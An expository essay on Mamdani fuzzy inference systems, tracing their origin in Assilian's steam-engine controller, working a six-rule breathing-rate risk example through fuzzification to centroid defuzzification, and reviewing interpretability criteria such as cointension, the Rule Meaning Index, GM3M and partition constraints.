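# Transparency of Mamdani fuzzy systems and the case for readable rule bases in high-stakes decisions

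## How a Mamdani system turns rules into an answer

A Mamdani fuzzy system is a computer program that uses rules written in ordinary words to turn measurements into a number. One rule might be "If breathing rate is high and oxygen is low, then risk is high." Each descriptive word, such as "high", has a curve that gives how well the word fits a particular reading, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The program works out how far each rule applies to the case, then combines the rules' conclusions into a single number. The method is named after Ebrahim Mamdani, an electrical engineer at Queen Mary College in London, who built the first such system in 1974 with his doctoral student S. Assilian.

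Engineers adopted the method to control machinery, but it appeals for decisions about people because a doctor or safety inspector with no training in mathematics can read the rules. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes tools for building fuzzy systems, recommends Mamdani systems for work such as medical diagnostics. Its *Types of Fuzzy Inference Systems* gives as the reason that their rules are more intuitive and easier to understand. The strength of that reason depends on how the system turns the words in the rules into a number.

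### Zadeh's proposal and the steam engine

The idea of computing with words came from Lotfi Zadeh, the engineer who had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, Zadeh (1973) argued that the mathematics that worked well for spacecraft and machines was a poor fit for what he called humanistic systems, meaning systems in which human behaviour plays the main part, such as economies, cities and organisations. His reason, which he named the principle of incompatibility, was that as a system grows more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both exact and meaningful, until they reach a threshold beyond which "precision and significance (or relevance) become almost mutually exclusive characteristics".

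Zadeh stated the principle informally and did not try to prove it. He supported it by observing that people get through most tasks by summarising. The brain reduces large amounts of sense data to a few rough labels, which are good enough because most tasks tolerate a lot of imprecision. He proposed describing complex systems in the same way. A variable such as age would take words as its values, and if-then statements between words would express how one variable depends on another. The underlying theory would still be exact. For instance, if a man belongs to the class of old men to degree 0.8, Zadeh's treatment of "very" squares that figure, so the man is very old to degree 0.64. The imprecision enters when somebody chooses the words and draws the curves, and everything after that is arithmetic.

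Zadeh expected the main uses to lie in fields such as economics, management, psychology and medicine. The first working application was a steam engine.

Mamdani and Assilian originally wanted a controller that would learn its job from a human operator, but the operator taught it poorly. In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian attributed this partly to fatigue and partly to the fact that a person may know a sound policy, and be able to state it, without being able to turn it into consistent numerical settings. Zadeh's calculus offered a way to give the machine the policy as the person stated it.

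A small computer with 8K of memory controlled the plant, a model steam engine with its own boiler. It had to hold boiler pressure and engine speed at chosen values, called set-points, by adjusting the heat and the throttle. Every ten seconds the program took in the pressure error (the gap between actual and desired pressure), the speed error, and the change in each. It returned a change in heat of up to seven steps either way and a change in throttle of up to two. The vocabulary ran from "negative big" through "negative medium", "negative small" and zero to "positive big", and a table defined each term by the degree to which it applied at each value. On a pressure scale from −6 to +6, "positive big" applied to degree 0.1 at +3, 0.4 at +4, 0.8 at +5 and 1 at +6.

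Eleven rules governed the heater and eleven the throttle. In plain English, one heater rule says that if the pressure is well below or moderately below the set-point and is slowly approaching it, the heat should be raised by a medium amount. Assilian wrote the rules himself by dividing up the possible states of the engine and writing down what he would have done in each. Later accounts tend to embellish this origin. MathWorks (2005), for example, attributes the rules to experienced human operators.

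He also had the program store, for every action, the rules that had contributed and the shape of the combined output. This is probably the earliest rule trace, a list of the rules that fired for a case with the strength of each. On the first runs the pressure climbed well and then wandered about the set-point. Going through the printout, Assilian found three heater rules at fault. The worst left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was near the set-point and moving slowly in either direction. This let the pressure drift away unopposed, though the rule looked sensible on paper. He narrowed it, strengthened the other two, added four new rules, and deleted two throttle rules that had kept the speed stuck just off its target.

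The second version, with fifteen heater rules and nine throttle rules, held the pressure far more steadily. Assilian had earlier designed a conventional digital controller from a mathematical model of the engine, and he found it difficult to choose between its best response and the fuzzy controller's. Mamdani published a first account the same year, *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974), which described the program as an interpreter for fuzzy conditional statements. The joint paper that followed, *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (reprinted as Mamdani and Assilian, 1999), reported that the strategy in words had done far better than they expected. This evidence comes from one laboratory machine, and the designer ran it, corrected the rules and judged the results himself. Still, the repair is a concrete example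 of what advocates of readable rules hope for, since a person saw bad behaviour, traced it to a rule and changed that rule.

### Words as curves

A fuzzy set gives each number a degree of membership between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a number or does not. A membership function assigns these degrees. A(x) denotes the degree to which the word A fits the reading x.

A linguistic variable is a quantity whose values people describe in words, called terms. Lee (1990), in *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, gives the example of speed, which is "slow" below about 40 miles an hour, "moderate" close to 55 and "fast" above about 70. Between these speeds the membership functions slope, so 47 is somewhat slow and somewhat moderate. A variable's terms and their membership functions make up its partition.

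A degree of membership is not a probability. Jantzen (2004), in *Tutorial On Fuzzy Logic*, illustrates the difference with Zadeh's example of a man named Hans and his breakfast. If Hans eats three eggs on ten of a hundred days, the probability that he eats three eggs is 0.1, but the degree of ease with which he can eat them may well be 1. Similarly, when a breathing rate of 22 is "raised" to degree 0.6, the rate is known, and the 0.6 measures how well the word describes it rather than a 60% chance of anything. Jantzen acknowledges that the theory offers no formal procedure for choosing that figure, so a degree is precise but also subjective and dependent on context.

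A small invented system illustrates the computation. It takes a breathing rate in breaths per minute and an oxygen saturation in per cent, and returns a risk between 0 and 10. The thresholds were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They are not clinical, and nobody should use them to assess a patient.

| Variable | Term | Membership function |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | Normal | 1 up to 15, falling to 0 at 20 |
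| Breathing rate | Raised | 0 at 15, rising to 1 at 20, falling to 0 at 25 |
| Breathing rate | High | 0 up to 20, rising to 1 at 25 |
| Oxygen saturation | Low | 1 up to 90, falling to 0 at 95 |
| Oxygen saturation | Normal | 0 up to 90, rising to 1 at 95 |
| Risk | Low | 1 at 0, falling to 0 at 5 |
| Risk | Medium | 0 at 0, rising to 1 at 5, falling to 0 at 10 |
| Risk | High | 0 up to 5, rising to 1 at 10 |

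A rule joins a condition (the "if" part) to a conclusion (the "then" part), and the rules together form the rule base. Three terms for breathing and two for oxygen allow six combinations, so six rules cover everything:

1. If rate is Normal and saturation is Normal, then risk is Low.
2. If rate is Raised and saturation is Normal, then risk is Medium.
3. If rate is High and saturation is Normal, then risk is High.
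4. If rate is Normal and saturation is Low, then risk is Medium.
5. If rate is Raised and saturation is Low, then risk is High.
6. If rate is High and saturation is Low, then risk is High.

The rules are numbered only for reference. As Assilian noted of his own controller, they have no order, and a designer can add or remove one without rearranging the rest.

### The five steps

MathWorks' *Fuzzy Logic Toolbox* (2005) divides a Mamdani system's computation into five steps: fuzzification, the operator "and" or "or", implication, aggregation and defuzzification. The steps are simple enough to do by hand, for example for a patient with a breathing rate of 22 and a saturation of 93.

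Fuzzification means looking up each reading on the curves of its variable. A rate of 22 lies on the falling side of Raised and the rising side of High, and a saturation of 93 lies on the slopes of both its terms:

- rate: Normal(22) = 0; Raised(22) = (25 − 22)/5 = 0.6; High(22) = (22 − 20)/5 = 0.4
- saturation: Low(93) = (95 − 93)/5 = 0.4; Normal(93) = (93 − 90)/5 = 0.6

The second step combines the two halves of each condition. Zadeh's choice for "and" was the minimum (and for "or" the maximum), so a rule with the condition "x is A and y is B" has the firing strength

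w = min(A(x), B(y)).

The minimum operator gives a condition the lower of its two parts' degrees. TU Delft's course text *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* lists the product of the two degrees as another common operator. The minimum gives the following results for the six rules.

| Rule | Rate degree | Saturation degree | Firing strength | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal 0 | Normal 0.6 | 0 | Low |
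| 2 | Raised 0.6 | Normal 0.6 | 0.6 | Medium |
| 3 | High 0.4 | Normal 0.6 | 0.4 | High |
| 4 | Normal 0 | Low 0.4 | 0 | Medium |
| 5 | Raised 0.6 | Low 0.4 | 0.4 | High |
| 6 | High 0.4 | Low 0.4 | 0.4 | High |

Next comes implication, the passage from the condition of a rule to its conclusion. The program takes the curve of the concluding term and cuts it off at the height of the firing strength. For a rule with conclusion C, the clipped curve over the risk scale z is

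C′(z) = min(w, C(z)).

Rule 2 thus contributes the Medium triangle cut off at 0.6, which leaves a flat top from 3 to 7. Rules 3, 5 and 6 each contribute the High ramp cut off at 0.4, which rises from 5 to 7 and stays level to 10. Rules 1 and 4 contribute nothing.

"Implication" is a slightly misleading name for this. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and Zadeh's 1973 definition similarly allowed any conclusion where the condition failed. Assilian dropped that half of the definition. In his controller, and in Mamdani systems ever since, a rule whose condition fails adds nothing to the output. The TU Delft text accordingly describes the relation between condition and conclusion as a kind of correlation, which runs in both directions, rather than a logical implication.

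Aggregation, the fourth step, lays the clipped curves over one another and keeps the highest value at each point:

M(z) = max over all rules i of min(wᵢ, Cᵢ(z)).

For this patient, the outline M rises from 0 at the left end of the scale to 0.6 at 3, stays there until 7, falls along the side of the Medium triangle to 0.4 at 8, and stays at 0.4 to the end of the scale. Because the maximum keeps only the highest curve at each point, three rules for High at 0.4 produce the same outline as one.

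Zadeh's compositional rule of inference looks quite different. It builds one large table relating every possible input to every possible output, then combines the current reading with the whole table. The TU Delft text shows that the two methods are equivalent, because the maximum over the rules and the maximum over the inputs can be taken in either order. Swapping them splits the table into a separate calculation for each rule. In the text's worked example, a gas burner with three rules, both methods yield identical output sets. A reader can therefore take the rule-by-rule account above as an exact description of the computation.

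M is still a shape, and a user usually wants a number. Defuzzification supplies one. The usual choice is the centroid, the point at which the shape would balance if somebody cut it out of card:

z* = ∫ z·M(z) dz / ∫ M(z) dz.

The lower integral is the area under the outline. The upper integral can be found by splitting the shape into four pieces, multiplying the area of each by the position of its balance point, and adding the results.

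| Stretch of the risk scale | Height of M | Area | Balance point | Area × balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | rises from 0 to 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 3 to 7 | level at 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.00 | 12.00 |
| 7 to 8 | falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.47 | 3.73 |
| 8 to 10 | level at 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.00 | 7.20 |
| Whole shape | | 4.6 | | 24.73 |

The risk is 24.73/4.6, or 5.38. A program usually samples the outline at a set of points and sums over them, so the answer depends slightly on how closely spaced the points are. Using only the eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 would give 5.58 in this example.

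The steam engine controller took the action at the highest point of the output rather than at the centroid, or the midpoint if there was a plateau or a pair of equal peaks. For the present patient, that procedure returns 5, the middle of the stretch from 3 to 7, and the three rules for High have no influence. The same thing happened in a run recorded in Assilian's printouts. About half a minute in, with the pressure at the bottom of its scale, one heater rule gave a medium increase at strength 1 and another gave a big increase at strength 0.8. The program raised the heat by four steps, the peak of "medium", as it would have without the second rule. The centroid of the shape on that printout is about 4.9.

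That difference is the main reason for preferring the centroid. According to the TU Delft text, a Mamdani system that picks the peak has an output that jumps, because clipping and aggregation do not by themselves interpolate between conclusions. The smooth transition between rules, which people often regard as the whole point of fuzzy logic, comes from the final averaging. The centroid has drawbacks too, such as never reaching the ends of the scale.

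Along with the 5.38, the program can print the rule trace:

- Rule 2, rate Raised and saturation Normal, so risk Medium: 0.6
- Rule 3, rate High and saturation Normal, so risk High: 0.4
- Rule 5, rate Raised and saturation Low, so risk High: 0.4
- Rule 6, rate High and saturation Low, so risk High: 0.4

The trace holds information that the score does not. If a second patient has the same breathing rate but a saturation of 96, saturation is fully Normal and only rules 2 and 3 fire, at 0.6 and 0.4. The outline M is the same as before, so the answer is again 5.38. A nurse who saw only the scores would see no difference between the two patients, but the traces show that two rules about low oxygen fired for the first patient and none for the second.

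The main alternative to Mamdani systems within fuzzy logic is the Takagi–Sugeno system, described in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (Takagi and Sugeno, 1985). It keeps the words in a rule's condition but replaces the word in the conclusion with a linear formula in the inputs, so rule 2 might end in "risk = 0.3 × rate − 1.6" instead of "Medium". The system then averages the results of these formulas, weighted by firing strength, and has no shape to defuzzify. According to the textbook chapter *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems*, these systems are easier to fit to data and allow proofs of stability that engineers value, but they are less intuitive. Designers often choose them for accuracy as well. The 2026 release of the MATLAB tools still includes both kinds as standard, as MathWorks' *Fuzzy Inference System Modeling* shows.

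## What transparency means for a fuzzy system

People may mean different things when they call a Mamdani system transparent. A safety officer who must approve the invented risk score wants to know how it will treat every patient. The six rules help because the officer can see at a glance that none of them leads from low oxygen saturation to low risk. A nurse wants to know why one patient scored 5.38, and the rule trace is enough to explain that. The officer needs what *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls global interpretability, an understanding of the whole model, while the nurse needs local interpretability, an understanding of one output.

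The source of an explanation also matters. The trace records the arithmetic that produced the score. A neural network with millions of parameters offers no such usable record, so people call it a black-box model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the common way of explaining such a model as building a separate one that is supposed to copy most of its behaviour.

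After-the-fact explanations let a developer keep an accurate model, but they can be convincing but wrong. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a program that chose actions and a second model that described the program's strategy in words. Researchers trained the second model to imitate explanations from human players, so its descriptions could be plausible without matching what the program did.

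A developer can use both approaches. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) adds after-the-fact methods to a fuzzy model already meant to be readable, to serve its end users as well as its designer.

### Lipton's three senses

Lipton's complaint was that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided transparency into three properties, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them:

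- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning algorithm that produced the model. For a linear model, for instance, they can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

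A small Mamdani system is barely simulatable. Anyone can look up the degrees and take the minimum for each of six rules, but finding the centroid required a table of areas. A nurse could judge from the trace that the risk is somewhat above medium, but would need a calculator to get 5.38. Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

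Mamdani systems look strongest on decomposability, because each rule is a sentence and each term has a curve that anyone can plot. But Lipton also requires the inputs to mean something to a person, which excludes anonymous or heavily engineered features. He also warns that parts can mislead when read one at a time. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. A fuzzy rule has a similar weakness, since its effect on the score depends on which other rules fire.

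Whether a Mamdani system is algorithmically transparent depends on the definition. Lipton's definition concerns the learning algorithm, and a system like Assilian's, whose rules a person wrote, has none. If a genetic algorithm chose the rules by random variation and selection, the designer has no guarantee like the one for linear models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to the process that turns an input into an output. Every Mamdani system meets this definition because the five steps are the same whatever the rules are, so meeting it is weak evidence that anyone can understand a particular system.

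### The words and the curves

In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar separate two levels in a fuzzy system. The upper level consists of the rules, written in words. The lower level consists of the membership functions and the operators, such as the minimum, and it alone determines what the system computes.

In principle, the link between a word and its curve is arbitrary. If a programmer swapped the labels "Normal" and "High" for breathing rate everywhere, in the table of curves and in all six rules, every score would stay the same. But a nurse would now read that a normal breathing rate with normal saturation means high risk.

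The words matter because readers already attach concepts to them and draw conclusions from those concepts. Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, therefore require the explicit meaning of a rule, which its curves and operators define, to agree with the implicit meaning that a reader takes from the words. They call this agreement cointension, a term borrowed from Zadeh. It requires the reader's concept and the fuzzy set to cover nearly the same things.

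Fuzzy sets do not secure this agreement by themselves. Alonso and colleagues trace how the field came to accept that. Until about 1990, experts wrote most fuzzy systems by hand, with few variables, and researchers assumed people could interpret them. In the 1990s, programs began to extract rules from data, with accuracy as the goal, and the rules became very complicated. A program that adjusts curves only to reduce error can shift the curve for "high" until it covers values that people would not call high. Alonso and colleagues conclude that fuzzy logic is necessary for modelling what people express in words but not sufficient, and that some fitted fuzzy models are no easier to interpret than neural networks.

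Agreement is hard to test because a reader's understanding can't be observed directly. Readers take rules for logical statements and expect the laws of logic to hold, so Mencar and colleagues test only whether they do. They simplify the rule base as if it were pure logic, then compare its performance with the original's. If the two perform about equally well, the logical reading is a fair guide to the system.

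In the invented system, Rules 3 and 6 both conclude that risk is High when breathing rate is High, one for normal saturation and the other for low. A reader would naturally merge them into "If rate is High, then risk is High." For a patient with a rate of 25 and a saturation of 93, the original pair fires at 0.6 and 0.4 and gives a score of 8.14, while the merged rule fires at 1 and gives 8.33. Reading the rules as logic is therefore slightly inaccurate here, but not by enough to mislead anyone.

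Mencar and colleagues applied their test to existing classifiers that different learning methods had produced from one benchmark dataset. Some failed, even though they counted as interpretable by the usual structural criteria, such as rule complexity. In a companion paper, *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), the same researchers built classifiers with the test in mind and reported good accuracy, so failing the test is avoidable. Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar later applied the method to simple fuzzy classifiers that predict the course of a kidney disease, immunoglobulin A nephropathy, in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*.

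The test checks only whether the rules behave like logic, so a system can pass even if no clinician would accept its membership curve for "high."

### Measuring size and meaning

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts the many proposed measures into a two-by-two classification. One axis separates complexity from meaning, and the other separates the rule base from the partitions. Complexity corresponds to readability, the part of transparency that depends on size. Meaning corresponds to semantic interpretability, which depends on whether the terms mean the same thing in the system as they do to the reader. The table gives one measure for each cell.

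| | Rule base | Partition |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules | Number of membership functions |
| Meaning | Rule Meaning Index: how well the system's output fits each rule's own conclusion | GM3M: how closely the curves match an agreed starting set |

Measuring the top row requires only counting, which gives six rules and eight membership functions for the invented system. The bottom row is harder to measure. Gacto and colleagues found no widely accepted measures of meaning, and most of the studies they surveyed relied on counts.

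Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) proposed the Rule Meaning Index in *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*. A rule's score is how well its conclusion describes the system's output for a case that fits the rule's condition perfectly. The system gets the score of its worst rule. In the invented system, a perfect case for rule 2 gives an output of 5, which is Medium to degree 1. A perfect case for rule 3 gives 8.33, which is High only to degree 0.67, so the system scores 0.67. Rule 3 scores below 1 because the centroid falls short of the end of the scale, not because another rule contradicts it in that case.

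Earlier work often counted how many rules fire at once. Galende and colleagues object that several rules firing with similar conclusions add to the system's size without confusing its meaning. The meaning becomes confusing when the output contradicts one of the rules that fired.

GM3M, short for the geometric mean of three metrics, compares each curve with an earlier version that people regard as interpretable:

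GM3M = ∛(δ · γ · ρ).

Here δ falls as the peak moves, γ falls as the proportions of the left and right sides change, and ρ falls as the area changes. Each takes its value from the worst curve. Suppose a program fitting the system to data moved the peak of "Raised" from 20 to 21 breaths and left its feet at 15 and 25. In Galende and colleagues' version of the index, δ reaches 0 when a peak like this one has moved by 2.5, so δ = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. The sides now have lengths 6 and 4 instead of 5 and 5, so γ = 0.67. The area is unchanged, so ρ = 1, and the index is 0.74.

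The usefulness of such a figure depends on the starting curves. An expert may supply them, but Galende and colleagues used evenly spaced curves in their experiments, so a score of 1 there means only that the curves are still evenly spaced.

### Hard cases

A system might have 500 rules, each with two conditions, such as "If age is high and pulse is high, then risk is high." Each rule is clear, and its words may mean exactly what a doctor would expect, but nobody could hold the whole set in mind. Both Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) deny that such a system is simulatable, however simple its rules.

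Lipton points out that a large decision tree may still be easy to use, because each case follows one path through it. In a Mamdani system, a single output can depend on many rules, because every rule whose conditions hold to any degree fires, and short rules fire often. If each variable has three terms and every reading falls where two of them overlap, a patient's readings match four of the nine combinations of terms for any two variables. If the 500 rules have two conditions each and are spread evenly over those combinations, about 222 would fire for that patient.

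Aggregation by the maximum keeps only the strongest rule for each conclusion. If risk has three terms, at most three rules determine the score, and a three-line trace accounts for it exactly. The nurse could therefore follow each output, even though the safety officer could never review the whole system. The trace would still omit about 219 rules that fired, any of which might matter to a doctor for other reasons.

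A system with only six rules can fail in the opposite way. Suppose we redraw one partition of the invented system so that, on a saturation scale from 70 to 100, "Low" applies fully up to 97 and falls to 0 at 100, while "Normal" rises over the same stretch. Low now applies fully to nine-tenths of the scale. The printed rules and the number of curves are unchanged, but a patient with a breathing rate of 22 and a saturation of 96 now scores 8.14 instead of 5.38. The strongest line in the trace, "rate Raised and saturation Low, so risk High: 0.6", treats the saturation of 96 as fully Low.

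A nurse who trusted that line would believe the patient was short of oxygen. The system is simulatable and seems to meet Lipton's second criterion too, since each part has an intuitive explanation, but here the intuitive explanation is false. The curves would still meet several formal conditions, because every reading has a term and the degrees add up to 1. Comparing them with curves drawn by a clinician would reveal the error, if someone had collected those curves.

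In the last case, the words never had a settled meaning. Yadav, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification*, built a program that classifies chest X-rays as normal or as one of five conditions. A neural network processes the image, and a Mamdani system then applies 24 handmade rules to six numbers, F1 to F6, which come from the activations of the network's penultimate layer. Under the first rule in their table, the output is COVID-19 if F1 is High, F2 Medium, F3 Low, F4 Medium, F5 High and F6 Low.

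The layer has 256 units, and the article describes no step that reduces them to six numbers. It calls F1 "opacity level" and F6 "spatial patterns" and reports how strongly each feature influences the result, but it does not compare F1 with the measured opacity of an image.

A second table lists the rules that fired in six sample cases, with a clinical reading beside each. "If F1 is High and F2 is Medium" has the reading "Ground glass opacity pattern", and "If F3 is High and F5 is Medium" has "Bilateral involvement". Yadav and colleagues show no derivation for any of these readings, and the two tables conflict:

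- Rule 24 concludes tuberculosis in the rule base and requires F6 to be High. In the sample cases it requires F6 to be Low and supports a normal result, with the reading "Absence of pathology".
- In the COVID-19 case, rule 1 fires at 0.87 and rule 7 at 0.72. Under the minimum operator, rule 1 as printed in the rule base needs F3 to be Low to degree 0.87 or more, while rule 7 needs F3 to be High. On the article's own curves, Low has dropped to 0 before High begins, so no image could produce this trace.

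The clinical readings are therefore assertions. Five radiologists rated the system's explanations 4.45 out of 5 on average for comprehensibility, but a radiologist can easily understand a phrase like "bilateral involvement" whether or not F3 and F5 are related to it.

The rules also have limited influence on the diagnosis. The final score for each disease is 0.7 times the network's probability plus 0.3 times the fuzzy result. If the network's probability for one disease is more than 0.43 higher than for any other, the rules cannot change the diagnosis. Adding the rules raised the best network's accuracy from 97.8% to 98.7%.

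Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that any simulatable model is also decomposable. By Lipton's definitions, at least the fuzzy part of this model is a counterexample. Given the six numbers, a person could work through all 24 rules by hand and still not know what "F1 is High" means. To give the phrase a meaning, researchers could ask radiologists to grade the opacity of a set of X-rays without seeing F1, then check whether F1 rises with their grades.

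## Keeping the meaning of words such as "low" and "high"

Asking experts whether a curve fits its word is the most direct check, but some faults are visible in the curves alone. If "raised" and "high" have nearly the same curve, one of the words is redundant, even if a doctor would accept both curves. Researchers have turned such observations into formal conditions on a partition, the full set of terms for one variable. *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation* (Mencar and Fanelli, 2008) surveys these conditions and reports no agreement on which ones designers should adopt, so the following list is a common selection rather than a standard.

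### The conditions

In the table, A₁ to Aₙ are the terms of one variable from lowest to highest, and Aᵢ(x) is the degree to which term i fits the reading x.

| Condition | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | max over x of Aᵢ(x) = 1 | Every term fits some reading fully |
| Convexity | Aᵢ(y) ≥ min(Aᵢ(x), Aᵢ(z)) whenever x < y < z | No curve dips and rises again |
| Coverage | max over i of Aᵢ(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x | Every reading fits some term at least half |
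| Distinguishability | overlap of Aᵢ and Aⱼ ≤ a chosen limit | No two terms are nearly the same |
| Natural order | for some t, Aᵢ(x) ≥ Aᵢ₊₁(x) below t and Aᵢ(x) ≤ Aᵢ₊₁(x) above it | The lower term fits lower readings better |
| Sum to one | A₁(x) + … + Aₙ(x) = 1 for every x | As one term fades, its neighbour takes over |
| Few terms | n ≤ 9 | People can keep the terms in mind |

Normality and convexity concern one curve at a time. Mencar (2009), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, justifies normality on the grounds that people expect a quality to have at least one clear example. If the curve for a High breathing rate levelled off at 0.6, no patient would fully count as breathing fast, and no rule about a high rate could fire above 0.6.

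People expect a reading between two "high" readings to be high too, and convexity ensures that it is. Without it, a program fitting a curve to scattered data might make High apply to degree 0.8 at 26 breaths a minute, 0.3 at 28 and 0.9 at 30. A patient's breathing rate would then count as less "high" after rising from 26 to 28. Mencar allows exceptions for compound ideas such as "mealtime", which covers breakfast, lunch and dinner but not the hours between.

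Coverage and distinguishability conflict, since spreading the curves apart makes the words more distinct but opens gaps. Mencar defends the 0.5 threshold by pointing out that a reading in a gap has only a negative description, such as "not hot and not cold", although the language has a positive word for it, "warm". Alonso and colleagues describe the usual compromise of making neighbouring curves cross at 0.5.

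One misplaced curve can break both conditions. Suppose a program shifts the invented system's triangle for a Raised breathing rate four breaths to the right, so that it peaks at 24 instead of 20, and leaves Normal and High where they were. At 24.5 breaths, Raised and High both apply to degree 0.9. With normal saturation, the trace gives "Raised, so risk Medium" and "High, so risk High" at equal strength, and a nurse cannot tell which word describes the patient.

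At 19 breaths, Raised no longer applies and Normal applies only to degree 0.2. For a patient with this rate and a saturation of 96, only the rule for normal readings fires, at 0.2, and the score drops from 4.90 to 2.26. A nurse who saw only the score would not know that it came from a rule that barely applied.

Natural order fails most easily with bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves of different widths. The formula for such a curve is exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), where μ is its centre and σ its width. Suppose breathing rate has two terms, Normal with centre 14 and width 5, and High with centre 20 and width 2. The wider curve has the longer tail, so above 24 breaths a minute Normal is again higher than High. A patient breathing 26 times a minute is Normal to degree 0.06 and High to degree 0.01. Pota and Esposito write in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* that a weaker version of the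 order condition exists to accommodate Gaussian curves, but that partitions meeting only this version are often hard to interpret.

Mencar also requires the first and last terms to apply fully at their ends of the scale. If High were a triangle that fell back to 0 at 30 breaths a minute, a patient breathing at that rate would not count as high at all.

The sum-to-one condition is the most disputed. The shifted triangle violates it, with degrees that add up to 1.8 at 24.5 breaths and 0.2 at 19. Pota and Esposito favour the condition because it ensures both coverage and distinguishability. Mencar thinks there are technical reasons for it, but that interpretability does not justify it.

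### Two measures of overlap

Distinguishability needs a measure of how much two curves overlap. The Jaccard index divides the area the curves share by the area they cover together:

J(A, B) = ∫ min(A(x), B(x)) dx / ∫ max(A(x), B(x)) dx.

The possibility measure takes the smaller of the two degrees at each reading and keeps the greatest value found anywhere:

P(A, B) = max over x of min(A(x), B(x)).

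Both are 0 for curves that never overlap and 1 for identical curves that reach full height. In the original breathing-rate partition, Raised and High cross at 22.5, where each applies to degree 0.5, so P = 0.5, which is what a designer wants for neighbouring terms. The shift moves the crossing to 24.5 and raises P to 0.9.

The Jaccard index leads to the same conclusion, rising from 0.11 to 0.48 if the scale ends at 30 breaths. But High stays at 1 to the end of the scale, so the result depends on where the scale ends. Extending it to 40 breaths cuts the 0.48 to 0.22, although the overlap is the same. Possibility doesn't have this problem and is usually quicker to calculate. Its weakness is that a narrow curve inside a wide one with the same peak scores 1, however different their areas are. Mencar, Castellano and Fanelli (2007), in *Distinguishability quantification of fuzzy sets*, showed that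 possibility is a valid measure under mild conditions that interpretable partitions usually meet, and that procedures which minimise it also minimise similarity.

### What readers expect of the words

Most of these conditions began as common sense. Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, tried to derive some of them from the way people use words. Someone who has never seen the curves for "small", "medium" and "large" still knows that small comes before medium, and that anything small is also "at most medium". Bodenhofer and Bauer call a variable's terms interpretable if the relations that readers expect between the words also hold between the fuzzy sets. If R is a relation between two words u and v, Q is the matching relation between fuzzy sets, and S(u) is the fuzzy set for the word u, the requirement is

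if R(u, v), then Q(S(u), S(v)).

For example, R might be "u is a narrower term than v". The matching Q is inclusion, which means the curve for u is nowhere higher than the curve for v.

The strictness of this requirement depends on which relations the designer lists. In their first example, Bodenhofer and Bauer used only order and inclusion, applied to the three adjectives either alone or after "at least" or "at most". If each adjective's curve reaches 1, the requirement then amounts to keeping the adjectives in their natural order. They admit that this is too weak, because all three adjectives could share a single curve and still pass.

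Their second example adds "and" and "or", which brings the vocabulary to 173 expressions, and it also adds more expectations. For instance, nothing should be "small and at least medium", and "small or medium" should mean the same as "at most medium". They proved that all the expectations hold exactly when the three curves are in order, are convex and sum to one, again provided that each reaches 1. On this account, the sum-to-one condition follows from ordinary usage, contrary to Mencar's view.

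However, the proof relies on a particular definition of the two connectives, known as the Łukasiewicz operators. For two degrees p and q,

p and q = max(p + q − 1, 0); p or q = min(p + q, 1).

A standard Mamdani system uses the minimum and the maximum instead. At 17.5 breaths, Normal and Raised both apply to degree 0.5, so the minimum and maximum give 0.5 for both "Normal and Raised" and "Normal or Raised". A reader would expect 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which the Łukasiewicz operators give. With the minimum and maximum, only curves that jump straight between 0 and 1 could meet every expectation, and such curves would no longer be fuzzy.

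The difference matters in practice because some rules join terms of one variable with "or". Assilian's steam engine controller, for example, had a rule for pressure that was well below or moderately below its set-point. Pota and Esposito's practical argument for the sum-to-one condition is therefore the better one for a standard Mamdani system.

The account also relates words only to other words, a limit that no choice of operators would remove. The redrawn saturation partition, in which Low applied fully up to 97%, would pass Bodenhofer and Bauer's test, but a nurse would still misread it.

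### Seven plus or minus two

The limit on the number of terms has little direct support. It goes back to *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, which Mencar cites for the limited capacity of short-term memory. Mencar acknowledges that researchers still debate the figure and that more recent experiments on immediate memory found smaller limits. He nevertheless extends the limit to the number of conditions in a rule and rules in a system, because he argues that people can hold complex items in memory as well as simple ones, if there are few of them.

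Reading a rule base differs from recalling a list because the words are on the page, and "low", "medium" and "high" come in a familiar order. Assilian could pick out the faulty rules among his first 22, though it helped that he had written them.

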